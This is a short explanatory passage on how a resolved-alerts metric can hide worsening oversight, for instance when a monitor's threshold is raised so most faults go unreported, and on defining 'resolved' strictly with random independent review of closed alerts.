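The share of alerts resolved can also improve while oversight gets worse. In the earlier example of a system with 100 faults a day, a team could raise the monitor's threshold until it sent only 20 alerts a day, resolve them all and report a perfect score while missing at least 80 faults. "Resolved" also needs a strict definition, because an overseer can close an alert without investigating it. An organisation could count an alert as resolved only when someone has recorded its cause and confirmed that any necessary fix worked. An independent reviewer could reopen a random sample of closed alerts and check whether the recorded causes are correct.
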